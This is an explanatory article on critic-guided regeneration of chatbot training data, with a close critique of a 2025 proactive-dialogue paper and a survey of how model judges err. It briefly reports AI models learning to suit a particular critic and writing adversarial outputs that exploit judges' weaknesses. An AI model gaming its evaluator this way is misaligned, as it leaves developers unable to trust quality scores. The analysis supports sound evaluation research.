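# Critic-guided regeneration of chatbot responses for training data: how it works and what it guarantees

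## The regeneration loop and its parts

Critic-guided regeneration produces example conversations for training chatbots. One language model writes a response, and a second model scores it and gives reasons for the scores. If the response scores too low, it goes back to the first model for another attempt. The cycle ends when a response passes or the limit on attempts is reached. Developers then train a chatbot on the responses that passed.

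Chatbots need such examples because a language model first learns only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To teach it to answer, developers collect demonstrations, each of which pairs an input with a response worth imitating, and train the model further to reproduce those responses. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes paying human trainers for demonstrations and for rankings of several outputs for the same input. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which output people would prefer.

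People can write and check thousands of examples, but training sets have long been too large for that. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 5 million samples and 19 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By my rough estimate, which assumes three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that set once would take about 950,000 hours, or a year's work for some 475 people.

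Human readers also miss mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for flaws in summaries. People found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries when working alone, and in 78% when they could also see criticisms written by a model. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% with it. So a model can detect flaws that a paid reader misses. But in that experiment a person still decided which criticisms to accept, a step that an automatic loop removes.

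People's remaining job is to write down what a good response looks like. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) calls the general idea "scaling supervision": a model applies a small amount of careful human guidance to far more cases than people could judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges as a widely adopted way to evaluate open-ended answers, which have no answer key.

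### The parts and the procedure

The *generator* is the chatbot whose responses the developers want to collect. The *critic* is the model that scores each response and explains the score. Some papers call it a judge or a verifier. A *dimension* is one quality that the critic scores separately, such as relevance or accuracy.

The *threshold* is the lowest score at which a response passes. It can apply to each dimension, to the overall score, or to both. *UniToolCall* (2026), a project that builds training data for models that operate software tools, uses six dimensions and requires every score to be at least 4 and the average to be at least 8. Scores of 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 3 average 8 but fail because of the 3. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) uses only the average, so high scores on some dimensions can offset a low one.

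*Feedback* is the critic's written account of what went wrong and what to change. In *GRAID* (2025), a pipeline that produces training data for harmful-text detectors, the critic is prompted to score each constraint from 0 to 100. It must add a "fairly detailed and actionable instruction" for the next attempt only if a score falls below the threshold. That next attempt is a *regeneration*, and the *retry cap* is the maximum number of regenerations per response. The cap is three in *UniToolCall*.

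Together the parts make a short program:

```
response = generator(prompt)
for retry in 0, 1, ..., cap:
    scores, feedback = critic(prompt, response)
    if every score >= its threshold:
        return response                  # accepted
    if retry < cap:
        response = generator(prompt, response, feedback)
return nothing                           # discarded
```

With a cap of three, one prompt costs at most four responses and four calls to the critic.

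In an invented example, a user writes that they have just filled a petrol car with diesel but have not started the engine. The critic scores relevance, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 7 for each. The generator's first response is sympathetic and advises driving slowly to the nearest garage. The critic gives it 9 for relevance, 2 for accuracy and 8 for clarity, with this feedback: "Driving would pump diesel through the fuel system. Tell the user to leave the engine off and have the tank drained."

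The generator now receives the user's message, its failed response and the feedback. Its second response tells the user not to switch on the ignition, to get help pushing the car clear of the pump, and to call a breakdown service that can drain the tank. It adds that the user's insurance will cover the cost. The critic scores this response 9, 8 and 9, and it joins the accepted responses after one regeneration. The accepted text includes the statement about insurance, although nothing in the conversation shows what the user's policy covers.

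### Four procedures that look alike

Several other procedures combine a generator with a score, and papers use their names interchangeably. Suppose a generator, given the same prompt four times, writes responses that the critic would score 5, 6, 8 and 9, in that order, and the threshold is 7. Filtering scores the first response, discards it and leaves the prompt without a response. Rejection sampling draws again, without telling the generator what was wrong, and stops at the response that scores 8. Best-of-n, with n set to 4, draws all four and keeps the one that scores 9. If the scores had been 3, 4, 5 and 6, best-of-n would have returned the response that scored 6, because it doesn't use a threshold.

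Feedback-guided regeneration follows that list only up to the score of 5. Its second response is a rewrite based on the first response and the critic's reasons, so it could get any score, including one below 5.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | One response per prompt, a score and a threshold | The response if it passes, otherwise nothing |
| Rejection sampling | A generator that varies its responses, a score, a threshold and a limit on draws | The first response that passes, or nothing |
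| Best-of-n | n responses and scores that put them in order | The top-scoring response, good or bad |
| Feedback-guided regeneration | A score, a threshold, a retry cap, written reasons, and a generator able to act on them | The first version that passes, or nothing |

The term "rejection sampling" causes most of the confusion. It comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and checking each draw to decide whether to keep it. The table uses the term in that sense. People who train language models more often use it as Lambert does in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on chatbot training, to mean generating several completions, keeping the ones that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning on those. In the table's terms, this is best-of-n followed by training. Lambert calls best-of-n a "close relative" of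 rejection sampling that leaves out the fine-tuning.

Writing reasons to guide a rewrite takes computation that could instead go into drawing more responses. Saunders and colleagues compared the two approaches using roughly equal computation. Rewriting a summary in light of a well-chosen critique did about as well as picking the best of eight fresh summaries. Picking the best of eight rewrites made without any critique looked, if anything, stronger, though the results were noisy. Their smaller models gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting. The study used 2022 models on one summarization task, so the ranking may well differ today. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n and judge-guided revision both improved responses to medical and scientific questions, by varying amounts. Neither study supports assuming that feedback works better than drawing more responses.

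### Where the loop came from

The loop developed over about two years. In *Constitutional AI*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, asked it to criticise its own answer according to a written principle, and then asked it to revise the answer. They drew the principle at random from a set of 16 at each step. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts and used the revisions from every round for fine-tuning.

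This procedure has a critic and feedback but no threshold, so no revision could fail and trigger an extra round. An accurate critique is apparently not always what makes a revision better. Bai and colleagues noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For their larger models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision gave nearly the same harmlessness scores.

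OpenAI's loop for GPT-4, published in March 2023, added a test of the rewritten response. The loop targeted "closed-domain" hallucinations, meaning invented details in answers that should rest only on a text the user has supplied. GPT-4 wrote a response, listed the hallucinations in it, rewrote the response without them, and listed hallucinations again. If the second list was empty, OpenAI kept the original and new responses as a pair. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times.

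In the vocabulary above, that loop has one dimension, a threshold of zero detected hallucinations and a cap of about five rounds, and the same model serves as both generator and critic. Unlike the loop at the start of this section, it produced comparisons for the reward model's training data rather than demonstrations to imitate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. That increase reflects all of OpenAI's measures against hallucination, including the use of real conversations that users had flagged, so it doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

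*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned the cycle into a general method and tested it on seven tasks. A single model generates, criticises and rewrites a response for up to four iterations, using all earlier attempts and feedback as input, without any training. For dialogue, the feedback rated each reply from 1 to 3 on ten aspects, including relevance, safety and specificity. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of the time and its first drafts won 25.4%.

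The same method barely helped on mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the critic's failure to spot errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When the researchers told the system which answers were wrong, so that it rewrote only those, the gain for GPT-3.5 rose from zero to 4.8 percentage points. More rounds did not always help either. In one acronym-writing example, the total scores over four iterations were 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, as the scores for pronunciation and spelling rose and fell. A loop that returned its latest attempt would have returned the one that scored 12 if it had stopped after the third iteration.

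*Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback* (Ramji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate threshold for every dimension. Its method, ProMiSe, answers questions about a document. It begins with best-of-n and accepts the winner only if it clears the threshold on every metric. If not, the model writes one new version for each principle (more specific, more faithful to the document, more relevant), and ProMiSe uses the metrics to choose among them. The critic consists mostly of formulas that count overlapping words, though some runs also use a small model trained to check factual consistency. If no version clears all the thresholds, ProMiSe returns the best one it has, whereas the pseudocode above would return nothing.

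Ramji and colleagues also tested refined dialogues as training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an openly available chatbot from Meta, on about 8,000 synthetic dialogues. It scored 26.1 on a word-overlap measure when trained on the refined dialogues, and 24.6 when trained on the unrefined versions. The gain is modest, and the same kind of measure guided the refinement.

### The loop in current use

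The production pipeline that generated training data for Hermes 4, a family of open models that Nous Research released in 2025, uses the whole procedure. To make a typical single-turn example, the pipeline turns a passage of web text into another kind of document, such as a Wikipedia article into a rap song. One model writes an instruction inspired by the new document, such as a request for a rhetorical analysis of the song, and another model answers it. A judge then grades the answer on a rubric for that type of instruction, which usually covers coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, the pipeline iterates on it until the judge passes it, and discards the sample if it hasn't passed after a maximum number of iterations.

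Teknium and colleagues always used a judge with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the model that wrote the answer, because judges may recognise and favour their own writing. This was a deliberate departure from the GPT-4 loop and *Self-Refine*. They do not say whether the judge's reasons go back to the answering model, so this step may be closer to rejection sampling than the word "iterate" suggests. For tasks that a program can check, such as formatting a data file correctly, they used plain rejection sampling against roughly a thousand task-specific verifiers.

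More recent projects publish their retry statistics. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a loop that writes reference answers and checks them against a list of criteria, for up to five rounds. Answers needed 2.3 rounds on average, and fewer than 3% had still not passed after five. Those answers were discarded, and most of them were for prompts whose requirements interacted or conflicted.

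A failure rate below 3% is based on the critic's verdicts, so it could result from a lenient critic as well as from good responses. OpenAI is careful to describe the new responses from its loop as "without hallucinations according to GPT-4". The diesel answer, including the part about insurance, was likewise accurate according to its critic. This leaves open what a pass implies about a response, or about a chatbot trained on a million responses like it.

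## A worked example: collecting dialogues for a more proactive chatbot

Most chatbots only respond to requests, which makes small talk with them dull. In *Enhancing User-Oriented Proactivity in Open-Domain Dialogues with Critic Guidance*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out to train one that finds out what a person cares about and steers the conversation there. They call this user-oriented proactivity. Older "target-oriented" systems instead steer towards a topic the developers chose in advance, so they may keep bringing up films even if the person doesn't like films.

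High-quality training conversations of this kind were scarce, so the researchers generated their own with a critic and a retry loop. They published the algorithm, the prompts, a comparison that adds the components one at a time, and a test with real people, so readers can see which parts of the procedure contributed to the final scores.

### Four models and 800 invented people

Four language models take part. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of imaginary users. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, plays those users in conversation. The smaller Qwen1.5-32B-Chat is the generator, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, is the critic.

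To cover many walks of life, the researchers randomly picked 40 of the 43 mid-level groups in the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations. They had GPT-4 invent 20 people for each group, which gave 800 backgrounds of 50 to 100 words. The backgrounds include a name, career history, education, personality and hobbies, and some mention flaws. For example, Lucas Thompson, a procurement clerk at Google who runs trails and collects rare books, can be "overly ambitious". The researchers used 500 of these people for training, 100 for validation and 200 for the final test. No occupation group appears in more than one set, so the test users have jobs unlike those in the training conversations.

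Each conversation has five turns, each made up of one chatbot message and one user reply. In the first turn, the chatbot greets the user, who gives a short introduction. The other four turns are open-ended. The chatbot never sees the user's background. Its standing instructions are to learn about the user, avoid phrases like "How can I help you?", keep the conversation off itself, and not ask questions all the time.

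The simulated user also has instructions to stay in character, write one short sentence at a time, and avoid anything that resembles ending the conversation. The last instruction keeps every dialogue going for five turns. But it also means the simulated user can't leave when the chatbot pries, as a real person could, so only the critic can mark the chatbot down for it.

The critic's prompt asks GPT-3.5 to play the same person that Qwen is playing, so one model writes Lucas's replies and another decides how interested Lucas is. The critic reads the background, the conversation so far and the chatbot's new response. It then gives three scores from 1 to 5, each followed by a reason:

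- *Relevance* is how closely the response fits the user's background and interests.
- *Value* is how much substance it contains.
- *Interest* is how much the user would want to read it.

The prompt describes what scores of 1, 3 and 5 mean on each dimension, but not 4, which is the threshold on all three. It includes only the instruction to "be cautious in giving a score of 4 or above". For interest, GPT-3.5 therefore has to judge where a 4 falls between "reasonably interesting" and "deeply fascinated". Accuracy has no separate score. The prompt mentions incorrect information only as a possible feature of a response that deserves 1 for value, so an engaging response with one invented fact could easily pass.

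GPT-3.5 was also a weak judge by the standards of its time. Wang and colleagues cite *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) for the practice of using a model as a judge. One experiment in that study took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-4 rated the padded answer better 8.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and the third judge both did so 91.3% of the time.

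### The collection algorithm, line by line

With words in place of the paper's symbols, and one misprint corrected, the algorithm for collecting dialogues is as follows:

```
 1  for each user:
 2      chatbot greets; user introduces themselves     # turn 1
 3      for turn in 2, ..., 5:
 4          response = chatbot(history)
 5          scores, reasons = critic
 6          first_response, first_scores = response, scores
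 7          r = 0
 8          while any score < 4 and r <= R:
 9              response = chatbot(history, response, reasons)
10              r = r + 1
11              scores, reasons = critic
12          reply = user
13          save first_response, response, reply, first_scores, scores
```

The greeting on line 2 gets no score, which leaves four scored responses per dialogue. Lines 4 to 6 produce the chatbot's first attempt, score it, and save a copy for later comparison.

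Line 8 decides whether to try again, and it contains the misprint. The printed condition checks interest once and relevance twice, but omits value. The second "relevance" should almost certainly be "value", because the surrounding text requires all three scores to reach 4 and the retry prompt has a sentence for low value. Code that copied the condition literally would never retry a response because its value score was low.

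The same line has an off-by-one error. Wang and colleagues define R as the maximum number of regenerations, but r starts at 0 and the loop continues while r is at most R, so the printed algorithm allows R + 1. If R is 3, for example, it allows four regenerations. Writing `r < R` would match the definition. The paper gives no value for R, so the intended retry cap is also unclear.

On line 9 the chatbot receives a message that its response was unsatisfactory, with one issue for each of the one to three dimensions that failed. Each issue is a fixed sentence, such as one saying that the response lacks value, plus the critic's reason for that score. In the paper's diagram, a response scores 3 for relevance, 2 for interest and 4 for value, so its retry message would list two issues. The message also asks for a short response without an apology. Otherwise the chatbot might apologize for a response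 that the user never saw, and the apology would end up in the training data. The critic has read the background and the chatbot has not, so the critic's reasons can reveal facts that the user hasn't mentioned.

Line 12 passes the current response to the simulated user, whether or not it cleared the threshold. When the retries run out, this response is the last attempt, which may not be the best. The acronym example from *Self-Refine* has the same weakness. The saved record keeps the first attempt, but any attempts between the first and the last are lost. ProMiSe, the method of Ramji and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the best version so far.

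The short program in the previous section returned nothing when it ran out of retries. That works for single questions, but in a conversation the user needs something to reply to. A failed response therefore stays in the dialogue, and later turns build on it. The researchers deal with such failures only after the dialogue is complete.

### Dropping the "difficult" dialogues

A second algorithm decides which finished dialogues to train on. It looks at each response and compares the final scores with those of the first attempt. If $S_d$ is the final score on dimension $d$ and $S'_d$ is the first attempt's score, the response counts as difficult when

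$$\min_d S_d < \alpha \quad \text{or} \quad \#\{d : S_d > S'_d\} < \beta.$$

The first condition holds if any final score is below a minimum, α. The second holds if fewer than β of the three scores rose between the first attempt and the last. A single difficult response can remove the whole dialogue, including any good responses.

Wang and colleagues describe this as curriculum learning, which means training on easy cases before hard ones. The first condition is meant to detect users for whom the chatbot can't produce an acceptable response, and the second to detect users with whom it can't make progress. Users whose dialogues fail get a new conversation in the next round, when the chatbot should be better, but dialogues with users who stay difficult never enter the training set.

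If β is 1 or more, the second condition would remove the best conversations, because it excludes any dialogue with a response that passes at the first attempt. Such a response has the same first and final scores, so its number of improved scores is zero and it counts as difficult. A dialogue could then be kept only if the chatbot failed at first on all four responses and later improved every one of them.

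The paper gives the values of α and β only in an online appendix, but its results show that the filter can't have worked this way. In the first round, the chatbot had to regenerate 37.7% of its responses, so no more than 37.7% of dialogues could have had every scored turn regenerated. Yet the axis on the chart of easy samples runs from 60% to 85%. Either β was 0, which makes the second condition impossible to meet, or the code exempts responses that passed the first time. If β was 0, the filter only requires every response in the dialogue to reach a minimum score.

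### Four rounds of collecting and training

After filtering, the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on the remaining dialogues and used the new version to collect the next batch. They stopped after four rounds because the scores on the validation users had levelled off.

The first two rows below come from the paper. The third, calculated for this reference, is the second divided by the first.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
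|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses regenerated at least once | 37.7% | 37.9% | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| Regenerations per response | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.552 | 0.474 |
| Regenerations per response that failed at first | 2.08 | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.04 |

By round 4, the chatbot passed on the first attempt 76.8% of the time, up from 62.3%. The improvement came after round 2, when the chatbot had already been fine-tuned once on approved dialogues but still failed as often as the original.

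The third row hardly changes. Training made first-time failures rarer, but responses that did fail were still regenerated about twice on average, including those that never passed. Because the average is above two, some responses must have been regenerated at least three times, so the unpublished cap is at least three.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much computation the loop needed. If all 500 training users took part in every round, as the printed algorithm implies, each round had 2,000 scored responses. Four rounds then produced 8,000 first attempts and about 5,200 regenerations, each with a call to the critic. The loop raised the number of chatbot responses by about 65%, which is little extra computation for a dataset of this size.

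The same critic, GPT-3.5, produced all of these rates, so a falling regeneration rate could mean that the chatbot was becoming a better conversation partner or that it was learning to produce responses GPT-3.5 accepts.

### What each ingredient contributed

To test what each part of the method contributed, the researchers trained four versions of the chatbot and had each one talk to the 200 test users. GPT-3.5 scored the conversations.

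| Version | Relevance | Interest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no extra training | 4.522 | 3.629 | 3.620 |
| Trained on its own dialogues, no critic | 4.423 | 3.547 | 3.525 |
| Trained on dialogues collected with the critic | 4.534 | 3.672 | 3.639 |
| The same, with the updated chatbot collecting each new batch | 4.578 | 3.738 | 3.758 |
| The same, with difficult dialogues dropped | 4.858 | 3.943 | 3.925 |

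Training on unfiltered dialogues made the chatbot worse on every dimension, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of dialogues collected without feedback. With the critic and its retries added, the chatbot scored 0.11 to 0.13 points higher per dimension than it did when trained without a critic, but only 0.01 to 0.04 points higher than the original chatbot.

The gains of 0.012 for relevance and 0.019 for value are too small to distinguish from zero. The test users produced about 800 scored responses per version. If individual scores typically vary by half a point, chance alone would shift the difference between two versions' averages by around 0.025, and by more if responses within a conversation resemble each other. This rough estimate covers only the sampling of responses, and a second training run might move the averages further.

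Collecting each batch with the updated chatbot added another 0.04 to 0.12 points. The researchers gave the versions without this step the same number of collection rounds, so the extra gain shouldn't come from having more data.

Dropping difficult dialogues produced by far the largest improvement. It accounts for 83% of the total gain in relevance over the original chatbot, 65% of the gain in interest and 55% of the gain in value, even though it left fewer dialogues for training.

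This result makes the retry loop look less important than the paper's title suggests. Filtering out dialogues with low scores doesn't require retries or written reasons. The researchers didn't run the obvious comparison, which would score each first attempt, regenerate nothing, drop the dialogues that fall short, and repeat for four rounds. That version would probably lose many more dialogues, since one failure in four turns is enough to remove one, and retries may be worth having just to keep the supply up. But without that comparison, we can't tell whether the final chatbot needed them. The researchers also didn't try retries without feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critic's reasons from the effect of a second chance.

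The result in the last row is also circular, because GPT-3.5 both selected the training dialogues for quality and graded the chatbot trained on them. Such a filter would raise the grade even if it selected only for traits that GPT-3.5 scores highly.

Results for other chatbots are mixed. The full procedure raised the scores of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.26 to 0.30 points, close to the gain for the 32-billion one. For Vicuna-33B, a chatbot built on an older Meta model, it added 0.04 for relevance, 0.05 for interest and nothing for value. The paper's main comparison also lists higher scores for an untrained Vicuna-33B than the trained one has in these results (4.508 against 4.363 for relevance). The two tables may refer to different versions or settings. Either way, very little evidence from outside the Qwen family supports the claim that the method works across model families.

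### The same chatbot under a second critic

The researchers also had GPT-4 score the final conversations. GPT-4 had no part in choosing the training data, so its scores offer some protection against the circularity. The gains in the table below are the trained chatbot's improvements over the original in the paper's main comparison. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the seven general-purpose chatbots in that comparison, none of which had the new training. Both are calculated here from the published scores.

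| | Relevance | Interest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, scored by GPT-3.5 | +0.324 | +0.271 | +0.286 |
| Gain, scored by GPT-4 | +0.128 | +0.081 | +0.157 |
| Spread among seven chatbots, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.301 | 0.230 | 0.287 |
| Spread among seven chatbots, scored by GPT-4 | 0.253 | 0.093 | 0.120 |

The trained chatbot ranks first on all three dimensions under both critics, ahead of models more than twice its size. The gains under GPT-4 are only 30% to 55% as large as those under the other critic, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the two critics agree holds for the direction of the gains but not their size.

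One explanation is that part of the improvement consists of habits that GPT-3.5 in particular rates highly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found this effect in models trained directly on a judge's scores. The scores rose throughout training, but people who compared the models' replies with human-written ones in a blind test never preferred the models' replies. The judge had been giving higher scores for length, explicit reasoning and surface coherence. The effect should be milder here, because four rounds of retries and filtering create a weaker incentive than training directly on the scores.

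The other explanation is that a tenth of a point represents a different amount of improvement for each critic. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that two judges may be given the same five-point scale, yet one may use all five values and the other only three. Judges can also score within too narrow a range. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on exam essays marked out of 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. A judge like that would raise its score only slightly for a large improvement.

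The spreads suggest that something similar happened with GPT-4. Its interest scores for the seven ordinary chatbots fell within 0.093 points of each other, while GPT-3.5's spanned 0.230. Relative to each critic's own spread, the gain in interest is only slightly smaller under GPT-4 than under GPT-3.5, and the gain in value is larger, but the gain in relevance is still about half as large. Relevance scores were already near the top of the scale, at 4.69 out of 5 under GPT-4, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the training closed 70% of the remaining gap to a perfect score according to GPT-3.5 and 41% according to GPT-4. The spread of seven chatbots is a crude measure, but it suggests that relevance is where the chatbot most likely learned to suit its critic.

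The baseline for these gains is in doubt. In the main comparison, GPT-3.5 gives the original chatbot 4.534, 3.672 and 3.639, exactly the scores that the ablation reports for the version trained on critic-guided dialogues. The ablation and a third table, on model sizes, both list the original chatbot at 4.522, 3.629 and 3.620. The paper's headline average improvement of 8.2% also matches these lower scores. The row in the main comparison is probably the mistake, and Wang and colleagues kept it in the published conference version. With the lower baseline, the gains under GPT-3.5 become 0.336, 0.314 and 0.305, which slightly widens the gap between the critics. If the whole row belongs to the wrong chatbot, the gains under GPT-4 also use the wrong baseline, but no other table allows a check.

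Closer agreement between the critics would not have settled the matter either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write adversarial outputs, meaning text that exploits a judge's weaknesses. These outputs earned high scores from the stronger judge that the researchers had held back as a gold standard, and the same approach worked on a widely used benchmark. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could easily share weaknesses, since they come from the same company and here scored conversations with the same simulated users on the same three dimensions.

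### The test with people

The paper's best evidence comes from a human evaluation that involved neither critic. The researchers put their trained chatbot online next to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had been the strongest competitor in the GPT-3.5 evaluation. They recruited 62 people to chat with both and then compare them, without knowing which was which. Participants could pose as anyone and talk about anything.

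Overall, 79.4% of participants preferred the trained chatbot to a model with more than twice as many parameters. For relevance, 82.5% preferred it, as did 77.8% for interest and 76.2% for value. These percentages correspond to 50, 52, 49 and 48 people out of 63, so the paper's count of participants or its percentages must be slightly off. With so few people, the true overall preference could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%, though even 68% would be a clear win.

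So the finished chatbot appeals to real people, including people who don't behave like the simulated users and could have stopped replying if they got bored. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the GPT-4 scores, that training only taught the chatbot to match GPT-3.5's preferences.

In the test, the participants and the critic preferred the same chatbot out of one pair. Wang and colleagues say this verifies the critic's alignment with humans, which is more than the test can support. The participants and the critic could agree on the better chatbot and still disagree about a large share of individual responses, and the loop depends on the critic's verdicts on individual responses. The participants also weren't checking facts, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy.

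The test also can't show that the loop caused the preference, because the two chatbots differ in much more than their training data. One is a Qwen model and the other a Llama model, and people may like Qwen's conversational style. GPT-4 scored even the untrained Qwen chatbot slightly above Llama-3-70B on all three dimensions. A test of the retries alone would compare two copies of the same Qwen model, with the same instructions and the same number of training dialogues. One copy would be trained on dialogues collected with regeneration, and the other on dialogues collected by filtering first attempts.

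## Designing the critic and measuring its errors

Wang and colleagues' critic had no score for accuracy and no description of its passing score. Both gaps are in the prompt, the easiest part of a loop to change. Other errors persist even with a careful prompt, and they vary so much between models and tasks that developers have to measure them on their own data.

### Design choices

A dimension belongs in the prompt if a low score on it would make a response unfit for training. In the diesel example, the claim about the user's insurance might be true, so a critic checking for false statements could reasonably accept it. A separate dimension for claims that the conversation doesn't support would have covered it. But every dimension adds a chance of rejecting a good response, so the list should stay short.

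Each score needs a description in words, above all the passing score and the one just below it. For accuracy on a five-point scale with a threshold of 4, the prompt might say:

- 4: Every factual claim is correct, though a useful detail may be missing.
- 3: One claim is wrong or unsupported, but acting on it would do no harm.

When the prompt doesn't cover a case, the score depends on the model's interpretation. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers under the official rubric. The rubric doesn't cover answers that reach the correct conclusion but omit the decisive section of the law. On three such answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 marks out of 10 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Twenty-two of the models averaged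 5 or more, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. If the developers had wanted the strict reading, adding more models would not have revealed the problem, but having two people score a few dozen responses might have, because their disagreements point to gaps in the rubric.

One of the 26 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every answer either 3.5 or 7.5. With that critic, thresholds of 4, 5, 6 and 7 would all accept the same responses.

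Yes/no criteria avoid the problem of vague middle scores. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested four critics in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). The critics were robust on two benchmarks that mostly called for yes/no judgments about harmful or dangerous content, and more fragile when they marked school essays from 1 to 6. Each test used only ten samples per benchmark, and essays may simply be harder to judge, so this is weak evidence about the format. A better argument for yes/no criteria is that a failed one shows exactly what the generator needs to fix. Numerical scores, however, let developers move the threshold later and let the loop keep the best of several failed attempts, as ProMiSe does.

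The critic can score all dimensions in one call or each in a separate call. With separate calls, the model doesn't have its earlier scores in context when it scores the next dimension. Separate calls send the same conversation several times, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that costs rise far less than the number of requests. The paper tested critics on nine sets of human-labelled responses and reached the same main conclusions with separate calls as with the whole rubric in one call. The main reason to use separate calls is therefore to reduce the halo effect, discussed below.

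The critic can be the same model as the generator or a different one. Using one model is simpler and cheaper, but that model may miss its own mistakes or, as Teknium and colleagues worried, favour its own writing.

A critic can also be too small for the job. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on pairs of responses designed to mislead a judge. Accuracy rose from 46% at 1.7 billion parameters to 62% at 4 billion, but only to 68% at 32 billion. On a broader benchmark, the largest version did no better than the smallest. No critic in the study came first on all four datasets, so a high rank on someone else's benchmark is a poor reason to choose a critic.

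### Noise

A noisy critic gives the same response different scores when rerun. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score two responses to each of 29 questions, rating each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to rerunning the critic and the rest to real differences in quality. By this estimate, a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

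The models' reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. In this setting,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between responses}}{\text{variance between responses} + \text{variance between reruns}},$$

so 1 means that reruns add no noise. The two figures put the noise at 42% and 23% of the variance. The pooled figure of 44.7% is higher than both, which suggests that it also includes disagreement between the two models, or differences between the two responses to a question.

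A critic's individual verdicts can be noisy even when its overall score is steady. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran the default critic of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares two models' responses to 500 difficult prompts. The critic was GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. Over three runs, the total score moved by about a point out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Such changes matter more in a regeneration loop than on a leaderboard because the loop acts on each verdict separately.

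Other studies found high repeatability. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0, and 94% of them got the same score every time, for a reliability of 0.977. Akarajaradwong and colleagues' three main critics had self-agreement scores of 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran their critic three times for *MTMCS-Bench*, a safety benchmark for models that handle images, and the average scores typically varied by a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale.

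Four differences between the studies probably explain most of the conflict.

Temperature is the most obvious source of variation between reruns. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1, which deliberately makes a model's output vary. In a separate test where the models chose the better of two responses, lowering the temperature to 0 cut the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* used a temperature of 0.7, which accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between reruns, depending on the critic.

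Yorke's critic varied at temperature 0, so temperature can't be the whole explanation. Its output format seems to matter too. In setups where the critic reasoned before giving a verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in setups where it gave only the verdict. Hosted models aren't perfectly deterministic even at temperature 0, and a small difference early in a long argument can lead to a different conclusion. Verdicts given without reasoning were more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Removing the reasoning also changed how often the default critic declared ties, from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%.

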